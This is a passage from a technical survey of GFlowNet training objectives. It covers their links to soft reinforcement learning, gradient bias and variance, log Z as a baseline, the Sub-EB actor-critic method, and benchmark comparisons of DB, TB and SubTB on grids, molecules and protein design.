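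Tiapkin and colleagues remove the bias by adding a reward of log P_B(s|s') for every step from s to s'. In the example with a uniform P_B, each of the two steps into y has a reward of log(1/2) = −0.693. This halves the weight of each path to y, so the two paths together have weight 2, the reward of y. The best policy is then the GFlowNet's correct forward policy.

| GFlowNet | Soft reinforcement learning |
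|---|---|
| log R(x) | Reward at the end |
| log P_B for a step | Reward for that step |
| log F(s) | Value of state s |
| Correct P_F | Best policy |
| DB | Soft Q-learning |
| Sub-trajectory balance and TB | Path consistency learning |

The value of a state is the total reward and randomness bonus the best policy can expect from there. At s0 it equals log Z, which is log 8 = 2.079 in the example. The untrained sampler has an expected reward of 0.402 and an expected randomness bonus of 1.386, which total 1.789 when added before rounding. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the shortfall, here 0.291, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from the sampler's distribution over trajectories to the correct one. Improving the policy in this reinforcement-learning problem therefore makes the sampler more accurate.

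Since F(s) corresponds to a value, it summarizes all the rewards reachable from s. At zero loss, the first choice of a sampler trained with DB depends on those rewards as much as it does under TB, although each DB loss term covers a single step.

Soft Q-learning trains a network to estimate the value of each possible step, which corresponds to the logarithm of an edge flow. Tiapkin and colleagues show that DB is a version of soft Q-learning with separate outputs for the state's value and the policy. The remaining differences are technical, in that soft Q-learning normally uses a target network, a replay buffer and a fixed P_B. Path consistency learning compares the values at the two ends of a stretch of trajectory with the rewards and log-probabilities in between. Deleu and colleagues prove that its loss equals the sub-trajectory balance loss up to a constant factor when P_B is fixed, and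 TB is the case where the stretch is the complete trajectory. When training is on-policy, TB's average gradient also matches that of policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of whole sequences that earned high rewards.

Deleu and colleagues tested these correspondences in experiments with corrected rewards. On six datasets where the sampler builds evolutionary trees, they measured the correlation between a tree's log-probability under the sampler and its log-reward. The correlations for TB and path consistency learning differed by at most 0.04, and those for DB and soft Q-learning by at most 0.05. DB and TB differed by as much as 0.28 on one dataset. Algorithms whose losses cover the same amount of the trajectory thus performed similarly, whether they came from GFlowNet research or reinforcement learning.

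The correction explains some earlier reports that reinforcement learning performed badly on these problems. According to Tiapkin and colleagues, the experiments in the original 2021 GFlowNet paper used no intermediate rewards and did not set the weight of the randomness bonus to the required value of 1. Some problems need no correction because every object has the same number of paths. For example, if a sampler assigns values to n variables in any order, each complete assignment has n! paths, and this common factor only rescales Z.

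The theory assumes that each choice leads to exactly one next state, which is normally true when a program assembles an object. It fits a learned P_B less well, because P_B then changes the step rewards while the policy is still adapting to them. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest treating this as a game between a player who sets the rewards and one who responds, but they have not worked out the theory. When they let their soft Q-learning method learn P_B on a grid, it did not converge any faster.

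### Rewards for unfinished objects

A local loss has less distance to cover if part of the reward is available before the end. Pan, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories*, developed this idea for rewards written as R(x) = exp(−E(x)), where E is called the energy and a low energy means a high reward. They assume that someone can also compute an energy E(s) for an unfinished state. The state flow then splits into a known and an unknown part:

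F(s) = exp(−E(s)) × F~(s)

The network learns only F~(s), the forward-looking flow, which covers what the remaining steps will add. For a step from s to s', the DB residual becomes

log F~(s) + log P_F(s'|s) − log F~(s') − log P_B(s|s') + E(s') − E(s)

The last two terms bring in the change in energy at the step where it occurs. In the example, suppose b has a partial reward of 4, so E(b) = −log 4 = −1.386, while a has a partial reward of 1 and an energy of 0. The start state has energy 0 by definition. With every F~ equal to 1 and every choice at probability 1/2, the first update already favours b. If a had received the partial reward of 4 instead, the first update would favour a:

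| First step | DB residual | Residual if b has the 4 | Residual if a has the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 → a | −0.693 | −0.693 | −2.079 |
| s0 → b | −0.693 | −2.079 | −0.693 |

The correct sampler is the same under both assignments. If b has the partial reward of 4, F~(b) only has to reach 1.5, because 4 × 1.5 = 6. If a has that partial reward, F~(a) must fall to 0.5, because 4 × 0.5 = 2, and training must undo the early preference for a. Pan and colleagues prove the general result by multiplying each F~(s) by its partial reward, which turns the new condition back into ordinary detailed balance. Misleading partial energies slow training or leave larger errors when it stops, but zero loss still guarantees correct sampling.

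The method works well when the reward is a product of factors that become known one by one. For example, in one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the sampler builds a set in which each element adds a fixed energy. Another natural case is a posterior over many unobserved variables that explain the data, where each factor can be included as soon as the sampler has chosen the variables it depends on. Pan and colleagues had this case in mind, since a full explanation of a video, for instance, may be too large to complete in every training run.

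Partial energies allow training on trajectories that never reach a finished object, from which ordinary DB learns nothing about the reward. On the set task, Pan and colleagues trained one sampler only on incomplete trajectories of random length, and it performed close to one trained on complete trajectories. This works only if the early energies contain enough information about the later ones.

TB cannot use partial energies because the intermediate energies cancel along a complete trajectory, just as the intermediate flows do. In the table's second case, the residuals along the path to z are −2.079 and −0.916, which again add up to the TB residual of −2.996 after rounding. Losses that check steps or stretches of a trajectory can use partial energies, which reduces their disadvantage in credit assignment.

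### Learned shares of the final reward

Often no useful partial energy exists. In *Learning Energy Decompositions for Partial Inference of GFlowNets*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2023) point out that computing the energy at every state can be expensive or impossible, and that the energy may fluctuate so much along the way that it misleads training. In their example, a sampler fills a bag with nine letters, and the energy is −1 if the bag has seven identical letters and 0 otherwise. A bag with six As and a bag with two each of A, B and C both have an energy of 0, although the first needs only one more A to reach −1.

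Jang and colleagues train a second model to assign each step a share of the final energy. The shares replace the energy changes in the forward-looking loss, and training pushes them to add up to E(x) along each completed trajectory. Many divisions satisfy this, including one that gives all the energy to the last step and so helps no earlier choice. To discourage that division, they randomly leave out some steps during training and require the average share of the remaining steps to match the final energy divided by the number of steps. For a single successful trajectory of nine steps with a final energy of −1, this loss is zero only if every step has a share of −1/9. If a step also occurs on many unsuccessful trajectories, its share moves towards 0. A step that adds another copy of the most common letter can therefore receive credit well before the seventh copy.

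Training still produces the correct sampler if the shares add up to exactly E(x) on every trajectory that ends in x. Otherwise, the sampler learns a different distribution, unless the loss also includes a term for the discrepancy. Jang and colleagues train the shares on trajectories collected during GFlowNet training, so the method still requires complete trajectories and extra computation. It also cannot give credit for a kind of success the sampler has never encountered. In the bag example, all shares are 0 until some trajectory produces seven identical letters. In their experiments, learned shares helped on bags, where partial energies helped little, and performed about as well as partial energies on the set task, where partial energies were ideal.

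### Credit to parts that many objects share

Some of the credit belongs to states that the sampled trajectory never visited. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) considers rewards that depend mainly on certain parts of an object, such as a ring in a molecule. The sampler may build the molecule without passing through the complete ring as an intermediate state, for example by adding the ring's last atom at the end. Training on that trajectory gives no flow to the state that consists of the ring alone, though starting from the ring would be a good way to find other molecules with high rewards.

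When strings grow by adding a letter at either end, a string of length n has 2^(n−1) construction paths, each of which passes through exactly one substring of length k. Suppose that two strings with equal rewards share one important substring of length k. With a uniform P_B, the expected ratio of the flow through the shared substring to the flow through all the others is 2/(n − k). For n = 10 and k = 4, this is 1 to 3. In a simplified model of TB with a learned P_B, the other substrings together tend to gain more flow than the shared one, unless the shared one already has more flow than all of them combined. This happens because TB reinforces the trajectories it samples, and trajectories that already have a large flow are sampled more often.

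Shen and colleagues propose choosing the backward policy with a guide that, for each finished object, prefers paths through parts that also occur in other high-reward objects. Training first fits P_B to the guide, then holds P_B fixed and trains P_F with TB. In the three-object graph, a guide of this kind would split y's reward between a and b in proportion to the average reward of the objects reachable from each. These averages are (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for a and (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 for b, so b would receive 70% of y's reward. The correct probability of starting with b then rises from 0.75 to 0.8, while the probabilities of the finished objects stay the same.

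The guide requires a quick way to tell whether a state is part of a finished object. This is easy for strings and sets. It is hard for graphs in the worst case, but usually fast when the nodes have distinct labels. The guide also depends on the reward being determined by an object's parts, and on the objects seen so far being representative. On one task, with strings of ten DNA letters, the average reward of the samples reached 73% of its target with the guide and 79.6% without it. Shen and colleagues suggest that overfitting may cause such failures. On another DNA task, only the guided sampler reached the target. The guide has no effect on a sampler that writes text from left to right, because P_B is always 1.

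## Bias and variance of the training gradient

In a large graph, averaging the loss gradient over all trajectories is infeasible, so each training step estimates it from a small batch of sampled trajectories. The variance of this estimate measures how much it changes from batch to batch. Its bias is the difference between its average over many batches and the gradient that training would ideally follow. With TB, the final reward affects the update to the first choice immediately, but the gradient has high variance. DB gives a gradient with less variance, but the reward takes longer to influence early choices, and the gradient has a bias that depends on DB's state flows.

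### The random target behind a choice

Madan and colleagues attribute the noise in TB to the part of a trajectory after a choice. At any intermediate state s, the TB residual splits into one part containing Z and the steps that led to s, and another containing the reward and the steps after s. Training moves the first part towards the second, much as a regression moves a prediction towards a measured value. The second part is a random target because trajectories that agree up to s can diverge afterwards.

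Suppose the untrained sampler in the three-object graph moves from s0 to b. The target for that move is log(reward × backward probability ÷ forward probability), where all three values depend on the next move. If the sampler continues to y, the target is log(2 × 1/2 ÷ 1/2) = 0.693. If it continues to z, the target is log(5 × 1 ÷ 1/2) = 2.303. The target for the first move thus depends on the next random move, and on a longer trajectory every further step adds another random term. This noise fades as training succeeds. Once the sampler moves from b to y with the correct probability of 1/6 and to z with 5/6, both targets equal log 6 = 1.792, the logarithm of the correct flow through b.

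DB replaces the random target with log F(b), which does not depend on how the trajectory continues. This target is wrong until training has corrected F(b). In the untrained network, it is log 1 = 0, lower than either random target. SubTB(λ) mixes both kinds of target. Madan and colleagues expect state flows to generalize faster than policies, because a flow is a single number per state while a policy is often a long list of probabilities.

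TB also creates an imbalance between long and short trajectories. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) points out that long trajectories sum more log-probabilities, so their squared losses tend to be larger and can outweigh the corrections to short ones. It proposes dividing each squared loss by the trajectory's length, which leaves the zero-loss solution unchanged.

### Why TB's average gradient is the gradient of a divergence

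Despite the noise, TB's gradient has a simple average when training is on-policy. Let Z* be the true sum of all rewards, and let Q(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ|x) / Z* be the probability that trajectory τ should have. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the sampler's distribution to the correct one is

KL(P_F‖Q) = sum over τ of P_F(τ) × log(P_F(τ) / Q(τ))

Whitammer and colleagues connected its gradient to TB's in the trajectory balance paper, and Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, developed the result. The derivation, with P_B and Z fixed and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the forward policy's parameters, takes four steps:

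1. The forward parameters enter the TB residual only through log P_F(τ), so the gradient of the squared residual is 2 × residual × ∇log P_F(τ).
2. The residual equals log(P_F(τ)/Q(τ)) plus a constant, log Z − log Z*.
3. The average of ∇log P_F(τ) over the sampler's own trajectories is zero, because P_F × ∇log P_F = ∇P_F and the probabilities always add up to 1. The constant therefore drops out, and the average TB gradient is twice the average of log(P_F/Q) × ∇log P_F.
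4. The product rule gives two terms for the gradient of the KL divergence. One is the average of log(P_F/Q) × ∇log P_F, and the other is the average of ∇log P_F, which is zero.

The result is

average of ∇L_TB(τ) over τ from P_F = 2 × ∇KL(P_F‖Q)

To check this on the example, let u be the network's score for b minus its score for a. When both options have probability 1/2, raising u by a small amount raises log P_F(b|s0) by half that amount and lowers log P_F(a|s0) by the same. The gradient with respect to u is therefore the residual on paths through b and minus the residual on paths through a. With Z = 1, the four equally likely paths give gradients of 1.386, 1.386, −1.386 and −2.996, with an average of −0.402. With the correct Z = 8, they give −0.693, −0.693, 0.693 and −0.916, with the same average. The gradient of the KL divergence is half of that average, −0.201.

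*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* restates the identity for the usual semi-gradient update, which treats the sampled trajectories as fixed and so omits the score term. On average, this update still equals the full gradient of a divergence over all trajectories the policy can produce.

The identity does not extend to the backward policy, because ∇log P_B does not generally average to zero under on-policy sampling. An error in Z therefore changes the average update to P_B. Off-policy sampling causes the same problem for the forward policy. However, *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) notes that the squared log-ratio still has its minimum at the correct distribution if the training distribution covers every possible trajectory. TB also does not need to reweight each trajectory, as methods that estimate a divergence from off-policy data usually do. Such reweighting adds variance when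 the training distribution is far from the one the divergence averages over.

The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(P_F‖Q) penalizes a sampler heavily for often producing trajectories whose correct probability is tiny, but less for missing a mode. Fawkes and Hartford show how to replace the squared residual with another function of the residual so that the on-policy gradient matches that of a different divergence. For the reverse direction, KL(Q‖P_F), the loss is r + exp(−r) − 1, where r is the residual. This loss is 4.39 at a residual of −2, where the sampler gives a trajectory far too little probability, and 1.14 at +2. Half the squared residual is 2 in both cases. On a grid task, samplers trained with losses of this kind found more modes than those trained with TB.

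The same derivation applies to DB one state at a time. At s0, DB's average gradient is twice the gradient of a divergence between the next-step probabilities and those implied by the current flows. F(a) and F(b) are equal in the untrained network, so the target is an even split and DB's first update does not favour b. DB therefore also follows a policy gradient, but one that covers a single step and relies on the learned flows for all later steps.

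### log Z as a baseline

A policy-gradient method for GFlowNets scores each trajectory τ by log(R(x) × P_B(τ|x) / P_F(τ)), the value of log Z that would balance the trajectory. The TB residual is log Z minus this score, so log Z acts as a baseline in TB. Policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from every score to reduce variance without changing the average update.

The size of the reduction is easy to see in the example. The figures below are for the gradient with respect to u from a single sampled path:

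| Loss | Average gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| TB with Z = 1 | −0.402 | 3.52 |
| TB with Z = 8 | −0.402 | 0.41 |
| DB with every flow at 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| DB with correct flows | −0.549 | 0.02 |

The best baseline here is the average score, 1.789, which corresponds to Z = 5.98 and lowers TB's variance to 0.32. Until the policy is also correct, the correct Z is slightly too high to be the best baseline. DB's variance with untrained flows comes entirely from the mismatch between Z and the middle flows, and disappears if Z is 2.

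With correct flows, DB's gradient varies little but is larger than TB's average gradient. F(b) = 6 is the flow that a correct sampler would send through b, but the current sampler still goes to y on half its visits to b, which is too often. Only TB's gradient accounts for those later mistakes.

Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues show that training log Z by plain gradient steps gives the same updates as a standard running-average baseline. With a learning rate of 0.1 for log Z, each batch replaces a fifth of the old average. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) likewise concludes that, for the forward policy, on-policy TB differs from directly minimizing the KL divergence only in how the baseline is updated.

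Some policy-gradient estimators keep the extra ∇log P_F term from the fourth step of the derivation. This term averages to zero but varies between trajectories. In the trajectory balance paper, Whitammer and colleagues calculate that TB has lower variance than these estimators near the solution. At the correct sampler in the example, TB's gradient is zero on every path, while the extra term alone has a variance of 0.19.

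### Losses that remove Z

If log Z is only a baseline, a program can compute it from the current batch instead of learning it. This is especially useful when one network has to handle many problems with different normalizing constants. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) trains on many computation graphs, each with its own Z, and warns that a wrong estimate of log Z can reverse the direction of the gradient. This happens in the example, where the path to x has twice the probability it should. TB lowers that probability with Z = 8 but raises it with Z = 1. On-policy, such errors cancel on average, but the gradient from any one batch can still point the wrong way.

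*Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* instead minimizes the variance of the scores within a batch. A correct sampler gives every trajectory the same score, log Z*, so the variance is zero. In the untrained example, three paths have a score of 1.386 and one has 2.996, for a variance of 0.486. The loss doesn't require a learned Z, but it needs at least two trajectories for the same problem, because a single score has no variance.

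*Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets* (2024) defines a contrastive balance loss on pairs of trajectories. The loss is the squared difference between the two trajectories' residuals, so log Z cancels. For two independent on-policy paths in the example, the average squared difference is 0.971, exactly twice the variance of the scores. The two losses therefore have the same minimum and, up to this factor, the same average value. In some experiments, the contrastive loss gave better results than TB and DB.

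In recent work, Fawkes and Hartford keep the batch estimate but generalize the loss to other divergences, treating the estimate as a constant when they compute the gradient. They note that the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained with a related loss that replaces log Z with the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) minimizes divergences directly and reduces the noise with control variates, which are quantities with a known average of zero that cancel part of the random variation.

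None of these methods removes the randomness in the target for an individual choice. A baseline shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the score for reaching y after b still differs from the score for reaching z. Only an estimate specific to each state can reduce that difference, and the flows in DB and SubTB provide such estimates.

### Noise and bias measured on a small grid

Madan and colleagues measured this trade-off on an 8 × 8 grid with high rewards near the corners and very low rewards elsewhere. They stored every flow and policy score in a table instead of using a neural network. They trained the sampler with SubTB(0.8) and, at various points during training, compared the gradients of DB, SubTB and TB for the same policy.

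At each point they sampled 1,024 trajectories and computed each trajectory's gradient with respect to the policy scores. They then divided the trajectories into sub-batches of 1 to 512 and measured the cosine similarity between each sub-batch's average gradient and the average over all 1,024. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the average similarity is positive, tiny gradient descent steps using the sub-batch gradients lower the full-batch loss on average.

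At the training batch size of 64, DB's gradients were most similar to their own full-batch gradient, TB's were least similar, and SubTB's fell in between. This is the expected order of variance, with DB lowest and TB highest. The absolute similarities are less informative than their order. Each sub-batch is a sixteenth of the full batch, so even pure noise would give a similarity of about 0.25, the square root of 1/16.

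Madan and colleagues then compared the small-batch gradients of all three losses with the full-batch TB gradient. They chose TB as the reference because the average TB gradient is the gradient of the KL divergence. In the middle of training, small SubTB batches matched the full-batch TB gradient better than small TB batches did, so the bias from SubTB's learned flows was smaller than the noise SubTB removed. The overlap between sub-batch and full batch should favour TB, which makes the result more convincing. With all 1,024 trajectories, where noise matters less, SubTB's gradient matched TB's imperfectly, but better than DB's did.

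Accurate flows might explain the result, since they are easy to learn on a small grid. To check, Madan and colleagues recomputed the gradients with exact flows derived from the current forward policy, though they still trained with the learned ones. SubTB behaved similarly with both, which suggests that the learned flows were good enough on this grid. The test does not show whether they would be as good in a graph with billions of states.

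The experiment covers one 64-cell grid and one training method, so it shows the gradients only at policies that SubTB training reached. It also omits the gradients of the flows, where DB makes much of its early progress. Its "bias" measures how far a gradient is from TB's. A small DB batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of DB's own loss for the trajectories being sampled, and that loss is also zero only when the sampler is correct. A low similarity to TB therefore shows that DB follows a different path during training, but not that the path is longer.

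### Evaluating the current policy

The table above suggests a way to combine TB's average gradient with DB's low variance. DB's flows describe what a correct sampler would do after b, but an unbiased policy gradient depends on what the current sampler does. Policy-based training therefore learns an evaluator V(s), the average random target from s under the current policy. In the example, V(b) is the average of 0.693 and 2.303, or 1.498. The logarithm of the correct flow is higher, at 1.792, and the difference equals the KL divergence between the current choices at b and the correct ones. Similarly, V(a) = 0.693 and V(s0) = 1.789.

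If these values replace the logarithms of the flows in the DB check on the first step, the gradient with respect to u is −0.402 whether the sampler goes to a or to b. It therefore equals TB's average gradient and has zero variance. The variance disappears only because the example has two equally likely options. In general, an exact evaluator removes the randomness that comes after a choice but leaves the randomness of the choice itself.

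Reinforcement learning calls this arrangement actor-critic: the actor is the policy, and the critic is the evaluator that scores it. The difficulty is learning V accurately while the policy keeps changing. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* proposes sub-trajectory evaluation balance (Sub-EB) for this purpose. Its loss has the same form as sub-trajectory balance, with V(s) in place of log F(s), but it differs in how training uses it:

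1. The current policy generates a batch of trajectories.
2. With the forward policy held fixed, training adjusts V to reduce the squared residuals over stretches of all lengths.
3. A policy-gradient step then updates the forward policy, using V to reduce the noise.

The underlying condition only requires the residuals to average zero under the current policy, whereas SubTB requires every residual to be zero. If this average is zero from every state, V equals the evaluator defined above.

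The squared loss does not quite enforce that condition. While the policy is wrong, individual residuals cannot all be zero, and moving the values of different states closer together can reduce the loss. In the example, the loss is smallest at V(a) = 0.894 and V(b) = 1.297, which are half as far apart as the true values. The policy update has a parameter γ that can limit the resulting bias. With γ = 0, the update uses only the next step and depends fully on V. With γ = 1, it uses the whole remaining trajectory and V is only a baseline, so errors in V add noise but no bias. The experiments used γ = 0.99.

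Sub-EB is most closely comparable to λ-TD, an older method that makes the same kind of policy update but fits V(s) only to what happens after s. Sub-EB also uses the trajectory segments that end at s. On a 256 × 256 grid, Sub-EB converged faster and more steadily than λ-TD, though their final accuracy was close, and both beat SubTB and a method with control variates. On a grid with 128 cells per side, all four methods reached a similar final accuracy, but Sub-EB and λ-TD reached it faster. On a 64 × 64 × 64 grid, Sub-EB and λ-TD performed almost identically. These results come from five runs per method, with 2,000 updates per run and 128 trajectories per update.

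Sub-EB's advantage over λ-TD can be credited to the evaluator's loss, since little else differs. Its advantage over SubTB is harder to interpret, because SubTB trained on trajectories that were uniformly random at first and gradually shifted towards the current policy, while the evaluator methods were on-policy throughout. The lowest reward on these grids was also higher, at 0.01 rather than the 0.001 or 0.0001 in Madan and colleagues' experiments, which made the modes easier to find with on-policy training.

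The samplers also built Bayesian networks, which are graphs that describe how variables depend on one another. With 10 variables there are about 4.18 × 10^18 possible graphs. Sub-EB's best 100 graphs had the highest average reward, and their diversity was similar to that of graphs from λ-TD, SubTB and a soft Q-learning method. Sub-EB also had the highest average reward on one of two molecule tasks, and it matched λ-TD and soft Q-learning on the other.

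The total running times on the grids, in minutes, show what the extra evaluator costs:

| Cells per side | SubTB | λ-TD | Sub-EB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68 | 63 | 77 |
| 128 | 52 | 44 | 54 |
| 256 | 119 | 87 | 124 |

Sub-EB took 4% to 13% longer than SubTB and 22% to 43% longer than λ-TD, so its faster convergence per update is a smaller advantage when measured by time. On the 64-cell grid, Sub-EB and λ-TD performed almost identically, but λ-TD took less time.

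Sub-EB can also train P_B together with the evaluator. λ-TD cannot do this directly because it needs a fixed P_B. On the grids, Sub-EB with a trained P_B performed best. A separate off-policy version samples backwards from finished objects with P_B and swaps the roles of the two policies, so the policy gradient updates P_B and the evaluation loss trains P_F. Combined with a search around high-reward objects, this off-policy version found more modes than ordinary Sub-EB on four sequence-design tasks, but matched the target distribution less accurately on three of them.

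## Measured training speed and sample quality

If the gradient arguments are right, samplers should learn quickly but noisily with TB, steadily but slowly with DB, and both quickly and steadily with SubTB. Benchmarks test this by training similar networks with different losses and scoring the resulting samplers. Common scores measure different things and can rank the same samplers in opposite orders.

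### Scoring a sampler

The most direct score is the distance between the sampler's distribution and the target. The L1 distance is the sum over all objects of the absolute difference between the sampler's probability and the target probability. Total variation is half the L1 distance, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect sampler to 1 when the two distributions have no objects in common.

Both distances need the probability of every object, which restricts them to small problems. Whitammer and colleagues estimated the L1 distance on grids from the last 200,000 objects visited in training. That estimate mixes samples from different stages of training and contains sampling noise. With 4,096 possible objects, even a perfect sampler could show an average L1 distance of up to about 0.11. Some papers divide the L1 distance by the number of objects, which shrinks its maximum from 2 to 0.0005 on the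 same grid. Madan and colleagues do not, so their values look far larger than earlier ones. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* avoids the sampling noise on grids by computing each object's probability exactly.

On larger problems, experimenters usually take a set of test objects and calculate the correlation between log R(x) and the log probability that the sampler produces x. For a perfect sampler, these differ only by the constant log Z, so the correlation is 1. But a sampler that produces objects in proportion to R(x)² also has a correlation of 1, because squaring the reward doubles its logarithm. Spearman correlation compares only rank order, so it is 1 for any sampler that ranks the test objects in the same order as their rewards.

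Other scores use only the best samples. One is the number of modes found, meaning distinct objects above a reward threshold, often with a rule about how different they must be. This number grows with the number of samples and does not measure how often the sampler returns to each mode. Another is the average reward of the best 100 samples. A correct sampler can score poorly on it. For example, if one object has a reward of 1,000 and a million others have a reward of 1, the correct sampler produces the best object only 0.1% of the time.

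The three-object graph shows how the scores can disagree. The greedy sampler in this table produces objects in proportion to the squared reward:

| Sampler | Probabilities of x, y, z | Total variation | Correlation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.125, 0.250, 0.625 | 0 | 1 | 3.75 |
| Untrained | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.375 | −0.08 | 2.50 |
| Greedy | 0.033, 0.133, 0.833 | 0.208 | 1 | 4.47 |

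The greedy sampler has a perfect correlation and a higher average reward than the correct one, but its distribution is wrong.

Papers often report diversity, the average difference between pairs of top samples, alongside the reward. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* warns that very high diversity is as bad a sign as very low diversity, since random objects are diverse. In its Bayesian-network experiments, SubTB's top graphs were about as diverse as those of the two policy-gradient methods, but only the policy-gradient methods matched the target distribution well, as measured by estimated total variation.

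Training speed is similarly ambiguous. Most learning curves measure training in trajectories or updates, so they don't show differences in how long an update takes.

### The comparisons of 2022

Whitammer and colleagues first compared the losses on grids. The reward is a low floor, plus 0.5 on a plateau near each corner and another 2 on a peak within each plateau. They used floors of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and two grids of 4,096 cells each, 64 × 64 and 8 × 8 × 8 × 8. Neighbouring plateaus are 32 low-reward cells apart on the two-dimensional grid but only 4 apart on the four-dimensional grid, where trajectories are also shorter.

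Over five random seeds, every loss reached the same final error. DB and TB usually reached it sooner than flow matching, and TB was slightly faster than DB on the four-dimensional grid. On the 64 × 64 grid, learning P_B instead of fixing it affected speed much more than replacing DB with TB.

The losses differed more on the molecule task, which has about 10^16 possible molecules and uses a neural network to estimate how well each one binds to a protein. Whitammer and colleagues tried 16 combinations of learning rate and reward exponent with three seeds each, and measured correlation on molecules not seen in training. TB had significantly higher correlations than DB and flow matching, although its results varied more than DB's. The best 1,000 molecules from TB were also more diverse than those from flow matching. TB's speedup of up to five times was relative to flow matching, not DB.

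The third task was to write strings of 120 bits from left to right. The reward depends on the distance to the nearest of 60 target strings hidden from the sampler. Each step adds a word of k bits, with k between 1 and 10, so a string takes from 120 steps with 2 options each (k = 1) to 12 steps with 1,024 options each (k = 10). For strings written this way, flow matching and DB are the same loss.

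TB had the highest rank correlation at every word length, and with one-bit words it found the targets faster than the other methods. Flow matching's correlation improved as the words got longer and the trajectories shorter, as expected if credit assignment is slow, though having many options per step also lowered it.

### Sub-trajectory balance in 2023

Madan and colleagues tested both losses on the grids with a floor of 0.001, then on a harder version with a floor of 0.0001 and peaks about 40,000 times that high. SubTB(0.9) converged faster than TB on every grid and varied less over three seeds. On the harder version, TB missed modes on every grid larger than 8 × 8, while SubTB still performed well. More random training trajectories helped TB, but it still missed modes.

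To test how much of this success depended on long stretches, Madan and colleagues trained samplers with SubTB only on stretches of up to four steps, and they still performed strongly. So on these grids, a sampler could learn well without any loss term directly linking its first choice to the final reward.

On molecules, SubTB with λ = 1 had a higher correlation than DB and TB when each loss used its best settings, and it was far less sensitive to poor settings. On the bit strings, it had the highest correlation at every word length. In another task, the sampler looked for amino-acid sequences that fit a given protein shape, starting from a random sequence of 40 letters and replacing one letter at each of 40 steps. Intermediate values of λ matched the target distribution best in this task.

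The most widely comparable numbers come from two tasks in protein design. In the first, the sampler writes peptides, short proteins of up to 60 amino acids, and a classifier estimates how likely each one is to kill microbes. In the second, it writes fluorescent proteins of exactly 237 amino acids. For each method, the experimenters drew a batch of sequences, 2,048 in the peptide task, and scored the best 100. Diversity is the average number of single-letter edits needed to turn one of these sequences into another. The table gives means and standard errors over three runs:

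| Task and year | Loss | Top-100 reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides, 2022 | TB | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 18.35 ± 1.65 |
| Peptides, 2022 | Flow matching/DB | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 12.61 ± 1.32 |
| Peptides, 2023 | SubTB | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 42.23 ± 3.4 |
| Peptides, 2023 | TB | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 31.42 ± 2.9 |
| Peptides, 2023 | Flow matching/DB | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 12.61 ± 1.32 |
| Proteins, 2023 | SubTB | 1.18 ± 0.10 | 204.44 ± 0.45 |
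| Proteins, 2023 | TB | 0.76 ± 0.19 | 204.31 ± 0.44 |
| Proteins, 2023 | Flow matching/DB | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 190.21 ± 6.78 |

Madan and colleagues note that SubTB's lead was larger on the longer sequences, and speculate that its benefits grow with length.

### Doubts about the early margins

The peptide results for flow matching/DB and for the three methods that are not GFlowNets are identical to the last decimal in both papers, so Madan and colleagues probably copied them from the 2022 paper. The TB results changed, apparently because of tuning. In the 2022 paper, the best learning rate for TB was 0.005, the highest that Whitammer and colleagues tried. Madan and colleagues tried rates up to 0.07 for TB and SubTB, but kept the old settings for the other methods.

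TB's reward rose by 0.05 between the two papers, almost as much as SubTB's lead of 0.06 over the improved TB. TB's diversity rose by 13 edits, more than SubTB's lead of 11. Flow matching and DB might also have improved with a wider search, so their disadvantage on peptides is probably smaller than the 2023 table shows.

The margins are also uncertain because each method was run only three times. SubTB's lead over TB in reward is about 1.7 standard errors on peptides and 2 on fluorescent proteins. The diversity scores for proteins add little evidence, because a score of 204 is not far below the roughly 225 positions at which two random sequences of 237 amino acids differ.

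The winning SubTB loss worked best on peptides and bit strings with λ = 1.9, a value that gives long stretches of the trajectory most of the weight. On a long trajectory, the complete trajectory has about 22% of the total weight, and all stretches that leave out at most five steps, including the complete one, have 92%. SubTB at λ = 1.9 is therefore much closer to TB than to DB, and its success on peptides is weak evidence for local checks. On fluorescent proteins, the best λ was 0.99, which spreads the weight much more evenly, but this was the highest value that Madan and colleagues tried there.

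The bit-string results are hard to compare across the papers because the reward changed. In 2022, it was exp(1 − d/120), where d is the edit distance to the nearest target. In 2023, the printed formula was exp(−d), where d is the number of differing bits. A string at distance 28 gets 79% of a target string's reward under the 2022 formula, but less than a trillionth of it under the 2023 formula. If the second formula is accurate, the two papers trained their samplers on very different problems, and flow matching used settings that Whitammer and colleagues had chosen for the easier one.

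### Side-by-side results from 2026

In *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026) ran DB, SubTB and TB under the same conditions, with five seeds each. They also ran forward-looking versions of DB and SubTB, which use rewards for unfinished objects. These losses were baselines for their own method.

Their tasks included sets, bit strings and molecules. For sets, the sampler picks 20 elements out of 30, 60 out of 80, or 80 out of 100, and the reward is the product of a fixed factor for each element. For bit strings, it can fill any empty position, so each string has many construction paths. This table lists average scores, with FL for forward-looking:

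| Task and score | Steps | DB | SubTB | TB | FL-DB | FL-SubTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of 20, modes | 20 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Sets of 60, top-1,000 reward in thousands | 60 | 110 | 161 | 45 | 507 | 532 |
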